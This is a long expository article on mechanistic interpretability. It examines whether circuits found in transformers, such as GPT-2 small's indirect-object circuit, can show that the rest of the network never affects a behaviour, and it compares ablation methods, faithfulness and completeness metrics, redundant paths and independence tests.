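# Can a circuit extracted from a large model certify that the model's other components never matter?

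## What would it mean for the rest of a network never to matter?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine and alter a neural network's internal activity to work out how it computes its outputs. Much of their work consists of looking for circuits, which are small parts of a network that reproduce one of its behaviours when researchers switch the rest off. If 26 of a network's many parts are enough for a behaviour, the others may seem to have nothing to do with it.

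An experiment can show that a circuit's components are enough to produce the answer on the sentences tested. Using the circuit as a guarantee requires a much stronger claim, that nothing else in the network can ever change the answer on any input, including inputs nobody has tried. Several other claims lie between these two, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

### Components that share one running total

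Today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and an MLP layer, a block of simple units called neurons that works on each position separately.

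These components are hard to isolate because of how they connect. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the connection as a residual stream, a running total at each token position that starts as the token's original vector and to which every head and MLP layer adds its output. Each component takes its input from this sum through one weight matrix and adds its output back through another. Whatever an early head adds stays in the sum until something later cancels it, so a head in the second layer can affect the eleventh layer directly as well as through the layers in between. The product of the early component's output matrix and the later component's input matrix, which the paper calls "virtual weights", gives the extent to which the later component picks up what the early one added.

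Li and Subramani (2026) conclude in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that any component's output can influence any component downstream of it. This influence is possible but not guaranteed. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head adds to only a small share of the residual stream's dimensions, often 64 or 128, and that two heads could use separate dimensions and never interact. But whether they do depends on the trained weights, and someone would have to establish it for each pair.

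Researchers represent the network as a graph, with a node for each component and an edge wherever one component's output can enter another's input. They choose how finely to divide the network into components. In the models that Li and Subramani studied, counting heads and MLP layers gives between 234 and 1,188 components, while counting single MLP neurons gives between 229,376 and 350,208. A circuit is a subset of this graph that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. The rest of the graph is the circuit's complement.

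### How researchers test a circuit

In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers of twelve heads each. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word here is "Mary", the indirect object. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The logit difference is the right token's logit minus that of a stated wrong token, here "Mary" minus "John", so it is positive when the model favours the right name. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and favoured the right name 99.3% of the time.

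Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. They counted each head separately at each token position, and by that count the circuit is 1.1% of the total. To test the circuit, they had to turn off the other heads by replacing each one's output in the running total with some other vector. This is called ablation, and there are three common substitutes.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant offset. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences had the same structure as the originals but contained three unrelated names, so the average kept what the sentences shared, including the fact that a name belongs at this point, and lost the information that one name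 had occurred twice. Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other input, such as the same sentence with three different names. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) chose it as their main method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, citing an earlier argument that zeros and averages take a model too far from the states it actually reaches.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with its complement ablated, matches the full model. Wang and colleagues compared two averages. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 away from the model's 3.56, a gap of 13%, so they credited the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. A more recent formula, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), also corrects for what is left when the researchers ablate everything:

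faithfulness = (average score of the circuit − average score with everything ablated) ÷ (average score of the model − average score with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit gets 1 and a useless one gets 0.

These figures depend heavily on the substitute. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested published circuits under different ablation methods and concluded that the scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuits. Scores in two papers from this year also vary with the method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) covers circuits extracted with resample ablation, including some for filling in the documentation of a piece of code. Under mean ablation, the circuits for this task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits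 kept accuracies of 0.14 to 0.68 under mean ablation but collapsed almost completely under zero ablation in the larger models.

When a circuit's score falls to nothing because the substitute has changed, the circuit itself is the same and only the values coming from outside it differ. The drop is therefore more than a measurement problem, because it shows that, for these circuits at least, the complement's values can change the output. *Circuit Condensation* accordingly does not claim that its circuits work with all other activity at zero.

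### Four claims of increasing strength

Some notation helps here. Let M(x) be the full model's output on input x, say its logit difference. Let C(x; a) be the output when the complement is held at the values a and only the circuit is free to respond to x. Let a₀ be one particular substitute, such as the mean. Z is a domain, meaning a stated set of inputs, and A(Z) is the set of values that the complement takes when the network runs on the inputs in Z. Finally, δ is the largest error that one is willing to tolerate. The claims are then:

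1. The circuit matches the model on average, with the complement held at one value: over a sample of inputs, |average of M(x) − average of C(x; a₀)| ≤ δ.
2. The circuit matches on every input of a domain, with the complement still held at that value: for every x in Z, |M(x) − C(x; a₀)| ≤ δ.
3. The circuit matches on every input of the domain, for every value that the complement can take there: for every x in Z and every a in A(Z), |M(x) − C(x; a)| ≤ δ.
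4. The circuit does so for all inputs: the same statement, with Z as the set of everything the network accepts.

The 87% from GPT-2 small supports a claim about averages. A claim about every input in a domain is stronger, because a circuit can match the model on average and still be wrong on each input. Suppose, as an extreme, invented case, that the complement adds 5 to the logit difference on half the sentences and subtracts 5 on the other half. Mean ablation replaces these contributions with their average, which is 0. The circuit's average logit difference then equals the model's, but the circuit is off by 5 on every sentence, which is more than the model's average margin.

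In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) define a version of the pointwise claim that software can prove for small networks. They call a circuit input-robust if its output stays within δ of the model's on every input in a continuous region, such as all small perturbations of a few chosen images, with the components outside the circuit fixed at the same values throughout.

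The next step adds "for every a". This makes the requirement stronger, because a circuit can match on every input in Z even when the complement is able to change the output. Suppose the output is c + g × r, where the circuit computes c and g, the complement computes r, and g and r are each either 0 or 1. Suppose also that g and r are never both 1 on the same input in Z. Holding r at 0 then gives an exact match on every input in Z. But if we take an input in Z where g = 1 and set r to 1, a value the complement takes on some other input in Z, the output changes by 1.

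Hadad and colleagues also call a circuit patching-robust if, at each of a finite list of reference inputs, it matches the model for every value that the complement can reach on the domain. A circuit could therefore have both of their robustness properties separately and still fail on an input outside the list when the complement takes a value other than a₀. They note that a single verification query can certify both kinds of robustness together. The "no influence" claim rules out such failures because it covers every input x combined with every complement value a.

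Whether anyone needs more than the pointwise match depends on what the circuit is for. The match is enough for predicting the outputs of an unmodified network on inputs from Z. If it held for every possible input, the model and the circuit with its frozen complement would be the same function. But "never matters" is naturally a claim about what would happen if the complement did something different, either because an engineer edited part of it or because an input from outside Z produced a combination that did not occur on Z.

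The phrase "every value that the complement can take" covers only values that the network produces on real inputs, which may not include a vector of zeros or an average. In that case a₀ is not in A(Z), and the claims are no longer strictly ordered by strength, because a circuit could match for every reachable value and still fail under zero ablation.

A second subtlety is that components' values can cancel when they occur together. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components whose outputs combine by exclusive-or, so the final output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One component computes x₂, two compute x₁, two compute x₁ XOR x₂, and the last is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂, and the component that computes x₂ is by itself a circuit that is exact on all four inputs. The other five combine to 0 on every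 input, so carrying their values over from one input to another changes nothing, and they have no influence on the whole domain, with zero tolerance.

But one of the x₁ components and one of the x₁ XOR x₂ components together also form an exact circuit, and its complement cancels in the same way. That complement contains the component that was the entire previous circuit. Flipping any one of the six outputs on its own also flips the final output. "No influence" therefore describes the complement as a whole, when its components take values that can occur together, and does not imply that each component in it is idle.

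The last step enlarges Z to include every possible input. The test sentence about Mary and John is about fourteen tokens long, and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁶⁵ strings of that length. Wang and colleagues drew their sentences from 15 templates.

### What a missing path proves

No amount of sampling establishes a "for every", but there is an argument that does so without running the network at all. It goes by wiring. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, define no influence for any process with inputs X₁ and X₂ and outputs Y₁ and Y₂. X₂ does not influence Y₁ if the part of the process that yields Y₁ factors through X₁ alone. For an ordinary function, this means that there is some d with

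Y₁(x₁, x₂) = d(x₁) for every x₁ and every x₂.

The definition applies directly to circuits, with X₁ as the prompt, X₂ as the complement's activations and Y₁ as the logit difference. Holding the complement at the values it would have had anyway changes nothing, so d must be the full model M, and the equation becomes the no-influence claim with δ = 0.

A diagram can sometimes show that an output does not depend on a particular input. Tull and colleagues use string diagrams, which Lorenz and Tull (2023) had applied to causal models in *Causal models in string diagrams*. Wires stand for variables and boxes for processes, with special symbols for copying a wire and for discarding one. To find out what Y₁ depends on, one first discards every other output. If all of a box's outputs are discarded, one can delete the box and discard its inputs instead. One then repeats this step, working back towards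 the inputs. If no path leads from X₂ to Y₁, X₂ is eventually discarded, and the remaining diagram computes Y₁ without it. This argument does not depend on what any box computes, so it holds for all inputs.

Tull and colleagues illustrate this with a kind of language model whose wiring follows the grammar of the text. In "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", Alice speaks to Claire after the last event involving Bob. No path runs from Claire to Bob's final state, so nothing about Claire can affect the model's output about Bob.

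Ordinary transformers do have a few missing paths of this sort. In GPT-2, only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. A last-layer head operating at the word "store" therefore can't affect the prediction after the final "to", because no layer remains to carry its output there. We can certify this from the architecture alone. Tull and colleagues observe that a trained deep network will typically have only approximate no-influence relations, not exact ones, because everything connects to everything. There can be exceptions, such as heads that use separate dimensions of the stream, but ordinary training doesn't particularly tend to produce exact zeros. Unless someone builds a language model with few connections from the start, the realistic question is how small δ can be.

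Missing edges mean something different in a published circuit diagram than in the drawings on which the missing-path argument works, although the two look alike. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output, trying to remove one edge at a time. It removes an edge by replacing the value the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this moves the model's predictions further from the original by less than a chosen threshold, averaged over the dataset, ACDC leaves the edge out of the diagram. For a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges.

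The other edges, nearly 32,000 of them, are still in the network and carry numbers whenever it runs. The diagram omits each one because its average effect, measured under one kind of substitution, fell below a cutoff. That is evidence for only the weakest of the four claims, and the missing-path argument works only if the connection is absent from the network itself.

The diagram of the circuit for the Mary and John sentences contains only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running in all of their main experiments. In preliminary checks, they knocked out the MLP layers one at a time, and the model still did the task well unless the missing layer was the first. When they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first together, the model could no longer do the task. Applying the missing-path argument to the diagram would therefore lead to the false conclusion that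 the MLP layers have no influence on the answer.

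## How can a circuit reproduce a behaviour and still omit components that affect it?

A faithful circuit can produce the behaviour when its complement is set to the substitute values, but the complement may still affect the behaviour in the intact network. A two-part network is enough to show how.

### Two paths that do the same job

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, consider a model with two identical paths that share no components. Call them P and Q. The model outputs 1 if either path delivers a 1, which is the logical operation OR. Take an input on which both deliver a 1, and let ablation set a path's value to 0:

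| Path P | Path Q | Output |
|---|---|---|
| running | running | 1 |
| running | ablated | 1 |
| ablated | running | 1 |
| ablated | ablated | 0 |

P and Q are each a perfectly faithful circuit alone. Researchers usually prefer smaller circuits, so they will keep one path and drop the other. If they keep P, they omit Q, which was also delivering a 1 and would hold the output at 1 if P failed. Ablating Q alone doesn't reveal this, because P still keeps the output at 1. Researchers have to ablate P as well, which is the idea behind Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

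The no-influence claim is also false for the circuit P. If both paths deliver 0 on some other input, replacing Q's 0 with the 1 it delivers on the first input changes the output from 0 to 1.

### Components that cancel out

The exclusive-or network of Hadad and colleagues, in which one component matches the output and the other five cancel, has the opposite problem. Its components take these values, and an odd number of 1s gives an output of 1:

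| x₁, x₂ | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The faithful circuit here is v₁. To test the other five, a researcher might patch in the values they take on a real input, say x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The result depends on whether the researcher patches them together:

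| x₁, x₂ | Output of the intact network | v₂ to v₆ patched together | Only v₂ patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Patching v₂ alone flips the output on both inputs where x₁ = 0, because v₃ keeps its old value and no longer cancels v₂.

A researcher can safely remove either of the two OR paths but not both. Here the researcher can safely replace all five components together but not v₂ alone. Someone who tests components one at a time can therefore wrongly conclude that a group is safe or unsafe to remove. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a circuit made of v₁, v₂ and v₃, with the rest set to 0. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so each looks essential, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves a working circuit.

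Of the 64 possible subsets of this network's components, 16 count as circuits because they reproduce the output exactly when the other components are set to 0. Eight of these omit v₁, and no component belongs to all 16.

### Contributions that never change

Mean and resample ablation can also miss a component whose output is constant across the tested inputs. Suppose the model's output is c(x) + r(x), where the circuit computes c, the complement computes r, and r is 5 on every input tested. Both methods replace r with 5, so the circuit gets a perfect score even though the complement adds 5 to every output. Zero ablation would expose this contribution by lowering each output by 5.

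The complement can only take the value 5 on these inputs, so it satisfies the no-influence claim. A certificate of no influence over a domain therefore wouldn't make it safe to delete the complement.

Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights, so researchers know in advance how the model works. Their model calculates, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". Its attention head uses the position of each token, which it receives through a connection from the input. Positions are the same for every text of a given length, so resample ablation leaves that information in place and the circuit omits the connection. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Earlier researchers had tested three search algorithms that used resample ablation, but graded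 them against the circuit needed under zero ablation, so the algorithms appeared to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit needed under resample ablation, all three found it perfectly.

Something similar happens in a trained language model. In a single-author preprint, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their averages, or with their values from other capital questions, also had almost no effect. These neurons' activations barely vary, typically differing from their means by 0.12, compared with a typical magnitude of 2.53. A search that used mean or resample ablation on these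 questions would probably omit all 12 neurons, although the model's margin depends on them.

### Noising and denoising find different edges

Researchers can run an ablation experiment in two directions. In noising, they run the network on a normal prompt and replace activations with ones from a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Alice gives the drink instead of John. They keep an edge if replacing its activation changes the output. In denoising, they run the network on the corrupted prompt and restore activations from the normal one, keeping an edge if restoring its activation changes the output. Most methods for finding circuits use noising.

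Chen and colleagues show that each direction has a blind spot. They describe three ways in which several components can feed into another, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. An AND gate needs all of its senders, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They built each gate in a toy transformer with two heads, where an ablated head outputs 0 and a running head outputs 1 (one of the ADDER's heads outputs 1.5). If s is the sum of the heads' outputs, the gates behave like this:

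| Heads running | AND: max(0, s − 1) | OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − s) | ADDER: s |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| one | 0 | 1 | 1 or 1.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising one head moves us from the top row to the middle row. The AND and ADDER outputs drop, so noising one head at a time identifies both heads in each, but the OR output stays at 1. Denoising one head moves us from the bottom row to the middle row. The OR and ADDER outputs rise, but the AND output stays at 0 because its other head is still missing.

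A noising search can miss one or both edges of an OR gate, depending on the algorithm. ACDC, the search by Conmy and colleagues, removes one edge at a time. Removing the first OR edge it tests changes nothing, so that edge stays out. The other edge then becomes essential, so ACDC keeps whichever edge it tests second. Edge Pruning, which learns a weight for every edge, also keeps one of the two, depending on its starting weights. Edge attribution patching (EAP) finds neither, because it uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all the other edges are still in place. Trying every combination of components would solve the problem, but N components have 2ᴺ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

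Chen and colleagues then work out the smallest set of edges that a circuit needs. To be as faithful as possible, a circuit needs every AND edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each OR gate. They call a circuit complete if removing it from the network destroys the behaviour as fully as possible. A complete circuit needs every OR edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each AND gate, because cutting one edge is enough to turn off an AND gate, but an OR gate keeps working until all its edges are cut.

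The completeness rule applies to one gate at a time. In the preprint version, Chen and colleagues say they assume that each gate feeds directly into the output, and the rule can fail when gates feed into other gates. In their example network, an AND gate and an OR gate both feed an ADDER. The rule calls for five of the network's six edges, but cutting only the two edges into the ADDER would eliminate the network's output.

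They also acknowledge that networks may contain other gates, such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two heads is running. Noising one head changes the output, and so does denoising one, so their method would label the gate's edges as ADDER edges. But removing both edges together would change nothing, whereas removing both from a real ADDER has the largest effect.

### What happened in GPT-2 small

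Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small, using both noising and denoising. They labelled edges as AND if only noising found them, OR if only denoising found them, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured how much of the gate's effect on the model's predictions remained. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which describes how far apart two probability distributions are. The OR gates had an effect of 0.28 with both edges in place, 0.27 with either one, and 0 with neither. Removing one edge reduced the effect of the AND gates from 0.50 to 0.04 or less, and that of the ADDER gates from 0.65 to between 0.32 and 0.36. This agreement with the theory follows partly from the labels, which already depend on what happens when a single edge changes.

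The OR edges into a component almost always came from heads that Wang and colleagues had found to have the same function, while the AND edges usually came from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that the heads feeding an OR gate serve as backups for one another.

A better test is to search in both directions at once and check whether the resulting circuit includes more of what the model uses. Chen and colleagues compared circuits with equal numbers of edges by removing each circuit from GPT-2 small and measuring how well the model still completed the sentences about Mary and John. Lower accuracy means the removed circuit contained more of what the model relied on to complete them.

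| Search method | Accuracy after removing 1,000 edges found by noising | Accuracy after removing 1,000 edges found by the combined search |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 32% | 26% |

The combined search also produced circuits that varied less across random seeds. Over 30 seeds, the 1,000-edge circuits that Edge Pruning found by noising differed from one another by about 90 more edges, on average, than those from the combined search. The difference was about 22 edges for ACDC and about 5 for EAP. We would expect this pattern if ACDC and Edge Pruning picked one OR edge more or less at random while EAP picked none.

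Chen and colleagues concede in the preprint that the combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than ordinary ones, which makes it hard to show directly that they are better. The two-path example predicts this, since P alone scores as well as P and Q together. The exception was EAP, the method expected to miss OR gates entirely, whose combined circuits were clearly more faithful.

Removing a circuit that omits a backup component can leave some of the behaviour in place. In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues removed circuits identified as producing harmful responses. Accuracy on the harmful dataset fell from 92.74% to 29.17% when they removed an EAP circuit, 31.44% with an Edge Pruning circuit, and 13.21% with the circuit found by their own method.

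### How the substitute changes the score

Miller and colleagues re-tested the GPT-2 small circuit in 2024 and found that small changes in method moved its score far from the original 87%. When they ablated the connections between components instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%. Resample ablation also tended to give lower scores than mean ablation.

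A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Compared with the substitute values, the natural values of the connections outside the circuit must then have shifted the model towards the wrong name. A negative score means the circuit favours the wrong name. Scores varied widely between sentences even with the same method, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

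Resample ablation is especially informative here because it runs the circuit on one input while the components outside it take their values from another, and the no-influence claim covers such combinations. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the entire model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they replaced all its activations with those from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because those activations carried the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% when only the components outside it took activations from the other prompt, which shows that those components could change the answer. This doesn't refute the researchers who proposed the circuit, since they only wanted to find where the model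 recalls the fact.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. The averages that Wang and colleagues used preserve the information that a name comes next, so their circuit only has to determine which name. A circuit found with zero ablation would also include the components that supply that information.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

A network can contain many faithful circuits, so finding one does not show that the rest of the network is unimportant. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried every possible circuit in small networks. They trained one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and found 85 circuits that did so perfectly with everything else removed. Some of these may differ only by an idle part, as some of the 16 circuits in the six-component network do. But even preferring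 smaller circuits did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

The problem got worse as networks grew. Méloux and colleagues defined an explanation as a circuit plus one consistent way of reading its neurons as logic gates. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. However, the number of explanations fell as a network learned more logic gates at once, up to four, so language models, which learn far more tasks, might have fewer. Méloux and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to large models. They also point out that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model. But it does matter to someone who wants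 to conclude from one circuit that the components left out are idle.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the same in large models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task, assuming the network is roughly linear near the inputs in question, so that its edges' contributions add up. Suppose four edges contribute 4, 3, 1 and −4, for a total of 4. The first edge alone gives 4, and so do the second and third together. The edges left out of each circuit sum to 0, but removing any single edge from the full network changes the total. A large model has so many possible subsets of edges that some are bound to have nearly equal sums. If the model's top answer leads by a wide enough margin, the small differences between these sums don't change the prediction.

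Researchers disagree about what the different circuits in real language models have in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, instead varied the method, trying 15,840 combinations of search method, ablation, scoring metric and other settings on GPT-2 small with the sentences about two people. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Their behaviour agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

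These findings can both be right. If the ablation helps define the task, circuits found with different ablations may be performing different tasks, whereas a fixed method applied to varied inputs may keep finding versions of the same circuit. Mahale's results give this some support, since the choices of ablation and corrupted prompts together accounted for 78.8% of the variation in the logarithm of circuit size. But these results come from one model and one task.

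The neurons in a circuit vary even between examples of the same task. Li and Subramani found that the neurons that recur across examples make up only a small fraction of each example's circuit. A circuit made of only the recurring neurons would therefore leave out most of the neurons used in each example.

Yavuz tested whether separate groups of neurons could each change a model's answer, using two-step questions such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, where the answer is France. In most cases the model then preferred France to Paris. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and often found two that shared no neurons but could each change the preference. Among the questions where replacing all 12 worked, this happened in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10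 for Llama-3.2-1B, and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for this comparison after looking at some of the results. Naming one of these subsets as the circuit for the answer would leave out other neurons that could change it on their own.

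## What do completeness tests check, and how have circuits scored on them?

Switching off one of two identical paths can expose the other. Wang and colleagues generalised this idea into a test of completeness. They call a circuit complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task.

### Removing the same heads from the circuit and the model

Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and K any subset of the circuit's components. Let F be the average logit difference over the test sentences. M∖K is the model with only K ablated. C∖K is the circuit with K ablated, so the complement is off as well. A circuit is complete if, for every K,

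|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.

K is off in both networks, and the rest of the circuit is on in both. The only difference is that the complement runs in M∖K and not in C∖K, so any gap between the two scores comes from the complement.

When K is empty, the completeness gap is the same as the faithfulness gap. When K is the whole circuit, only the complement remains in the model, and the gap shows how much of the task the complement can do alone. Other choices of K show what the complement does when only part of the circuit is removed. In the two-path network, the circuit P passes with K empty, because the circuit and the full model both output 1. It fails with K = P, because the circuit then outputs 0 while the model still outputs 1 through Q.

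The test takes a lot of computation because it must cover every subset K. Each of the 26 heads in the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John is either in K or not, which gives 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. For each subset, researchers would have to run the sentences through two ablated networks. Wang and colleagues judged this intractable and tried a small number of subsets instead.

Even passing the test on all 67 million subsets would not establish the no-influence claim, because F is an average. In the earlier invented case, the complement adds 5 to the score on half the sentences and subtracts 5 on the other half. If these contributions simply add to the circuit's, they average to zero whichever heads are in K. The circuit is then perfectly complete, even though the complement changes the score on every sentence.

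A circuit can also be incomplete when the no-influence claim is true. Suppose both paths of the two-path network deliver a 1 on every input in the domain. Q never takes any other value there, so it satisfies the no-influence claim. But P is incomplete, because Q keeps the output at 1 when P is ablated. Both results can hold because completeness depends on what the complement does when the circuit is damaged, and the no-influence claim only covers what it can do when the circuit is intact.

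### How the 26 heads scored

Wang and colleagues chose their subsets in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random. They also sorted the 26 heads into seven classes by function, such as the heads that copy the right name to the output, and removed whole classes. Finally, they ran a greedy search for subsets with large gaps, building K one head at a time. At each step, the search draws ten of the remaining heads at random and adds one of them. According to the main text, it adds the head that widens the gap most, but the algorithm in the appendix picks the head that changes the circuit's own score most.

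The random and whole-class removals produced only small gaps between the circuit and the model, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets whose removal left the two up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, which is 87% of the model's original 3.56. The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence.

The ten random draws were unlikely to include subsets like these. The appendix lists four of the subsets that the search found, each with four to seven heads. A random subset has 13 heads on average, and only 1.4% of the 67 million possible subsets have four to seven, so the chance that at least one of ten random draws falls in that range is about one in seven. Removing whole classes could not have found these subsets either, because each one mixes heads from several classes. The mix also made them hard to interpret, so Wang and colleagues knew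 their circuit was missing something but could not identify it.

The same tests were run on a simpler circuit of 13 heads. It omits eight backup heads that take over when certain other heads are ablated, two heads that push towards the wrong name, and three other heads.

| Heads removed from both circuit and model | Gap for the 26-head circuit | Gap for the 13-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.46 | 0.1 |
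| random subsets | small | large |
| whole classes | small | large |
| subsets found by greedy search | up to 3.09 | similarly large |

With nothing removed, the simpler circuit is closer to the model, so researchers who judged by faithfulness alone would have preferred the circuit that more easily fails the completeness test. It may be closer partly because it omits some heads that help and some that hinder, and their effects on the average can roughly cancel. When Wang and colleagues ablated the two heads that push towards the wrong name, the 26-head circuit's average rose from about 3.1 to 4.07, above the full model's.

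The gap of 3.09 shows that the complement has a large effect once the heads in K are ablated, so the complement can't be treated as idle while editing the circuit. The gap does not show that the complement changes the answer in an intact GPT-2 small, where those heads work normally.

### A circuit that becomes complete when it loses a part

In the winter of 2023–24, Niels uit de Bos and Iván Arcuschin found that completeness tests can give odd results. Their paper, *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, describes a model that adds the outputs of three components. Component A does the task perfectly. The other two always output −1 and +1, so they cancel. Ablating a component sets its output to 0.

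| Circuit | Score | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 (the full model) | 1 | yes |
| A | 1 | yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | no |

The circuit made of A and +1 fails with K empty, because the extra 1 makes its output wrong while the full model's output is right. Removing the +1 makes the circuit complete. The circuit was therefore incomplete because it had an extra component, although most people would expect an incomplete circuit to be missing one.

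Uit de Bos and Arcuschin trace the problem to the formula. It includes faithfulness as the case where K is empty, so every unfaithful circuit counts as incomplete, and its completeness score adds no information. The formula also only removes components from the circuit, so researchers can't learn from a bad score how to improve the circuit.

This is a good objection to the name "completeness", but a weaker one to using the formula as a test of the complement. For the circuit made of A and +1, the complement is the component that outputs −1. It matters because it cancels the +1, and the circuit fails the test. For the circuit made of A alone, the complement is two components that cancel each other, and the circuit passes. In both cases the formula correctly indicates whether the complement matters.

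A second objection is that, to score well, a circuit has to include every backup component, even ones that contribute nothing while the model is working normally. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin think one can argue for or against this requirement. A circuit could reasonably leave the backups out if it is meant to describe how the model usually does the task, but not if it is meant to support the claim that the omitted components never matter.

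### Testing what is left without the circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) avoids the search over subsets with an independence test that removes the whole circuit at once. The test checks whether the remaining components still carry information about how well the full model does. They shouldn't if the circuit contains everything relevant to the task.

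For each input, the test records the score of the full model and the score of the complement, which is the model with the circuit knocked out. It then measures how strongly the two lists of scores depend on each other, using the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, which also detects nonlinear relationships. To estimate how much dependence would arise by chance, it shuffles one list many times and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce more dependence than the real pairing. A p-value below 0.05 is taken to mean that the complement still carries information about the task, and the circuit fails.

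When K is the whole circuit, the completeness criterion uses the same ablated model as the independence test but compares only average scores. The independence test compares scores input by input, so it can detect when the components outside the circuit help on some inputs and hurt on others.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits, including two from models compiled by Tracr. For the other four, they also counted how often the circuit outscored the full model. A circuit equivalent to the model should do so on about half the inputs, and they accepted anything from 40% to 60%.

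| Circuit | Network | p-value for independence | Result | Inputs on which the circuit beats the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" so far | compiled | 1.000 | pass | always ties |
| Reversing a sequence | compiled | 1.000 | pass | always ties |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | trained, 2 layers | 0.669 | pass | 3% |
| Sentences about two people | GPT-2 small | 0.01 | fail | 24% |
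| Filling in code documentation | trained, 4 layers | 0.01 | fail | 10% |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | below 0.001 | fail | 7% |

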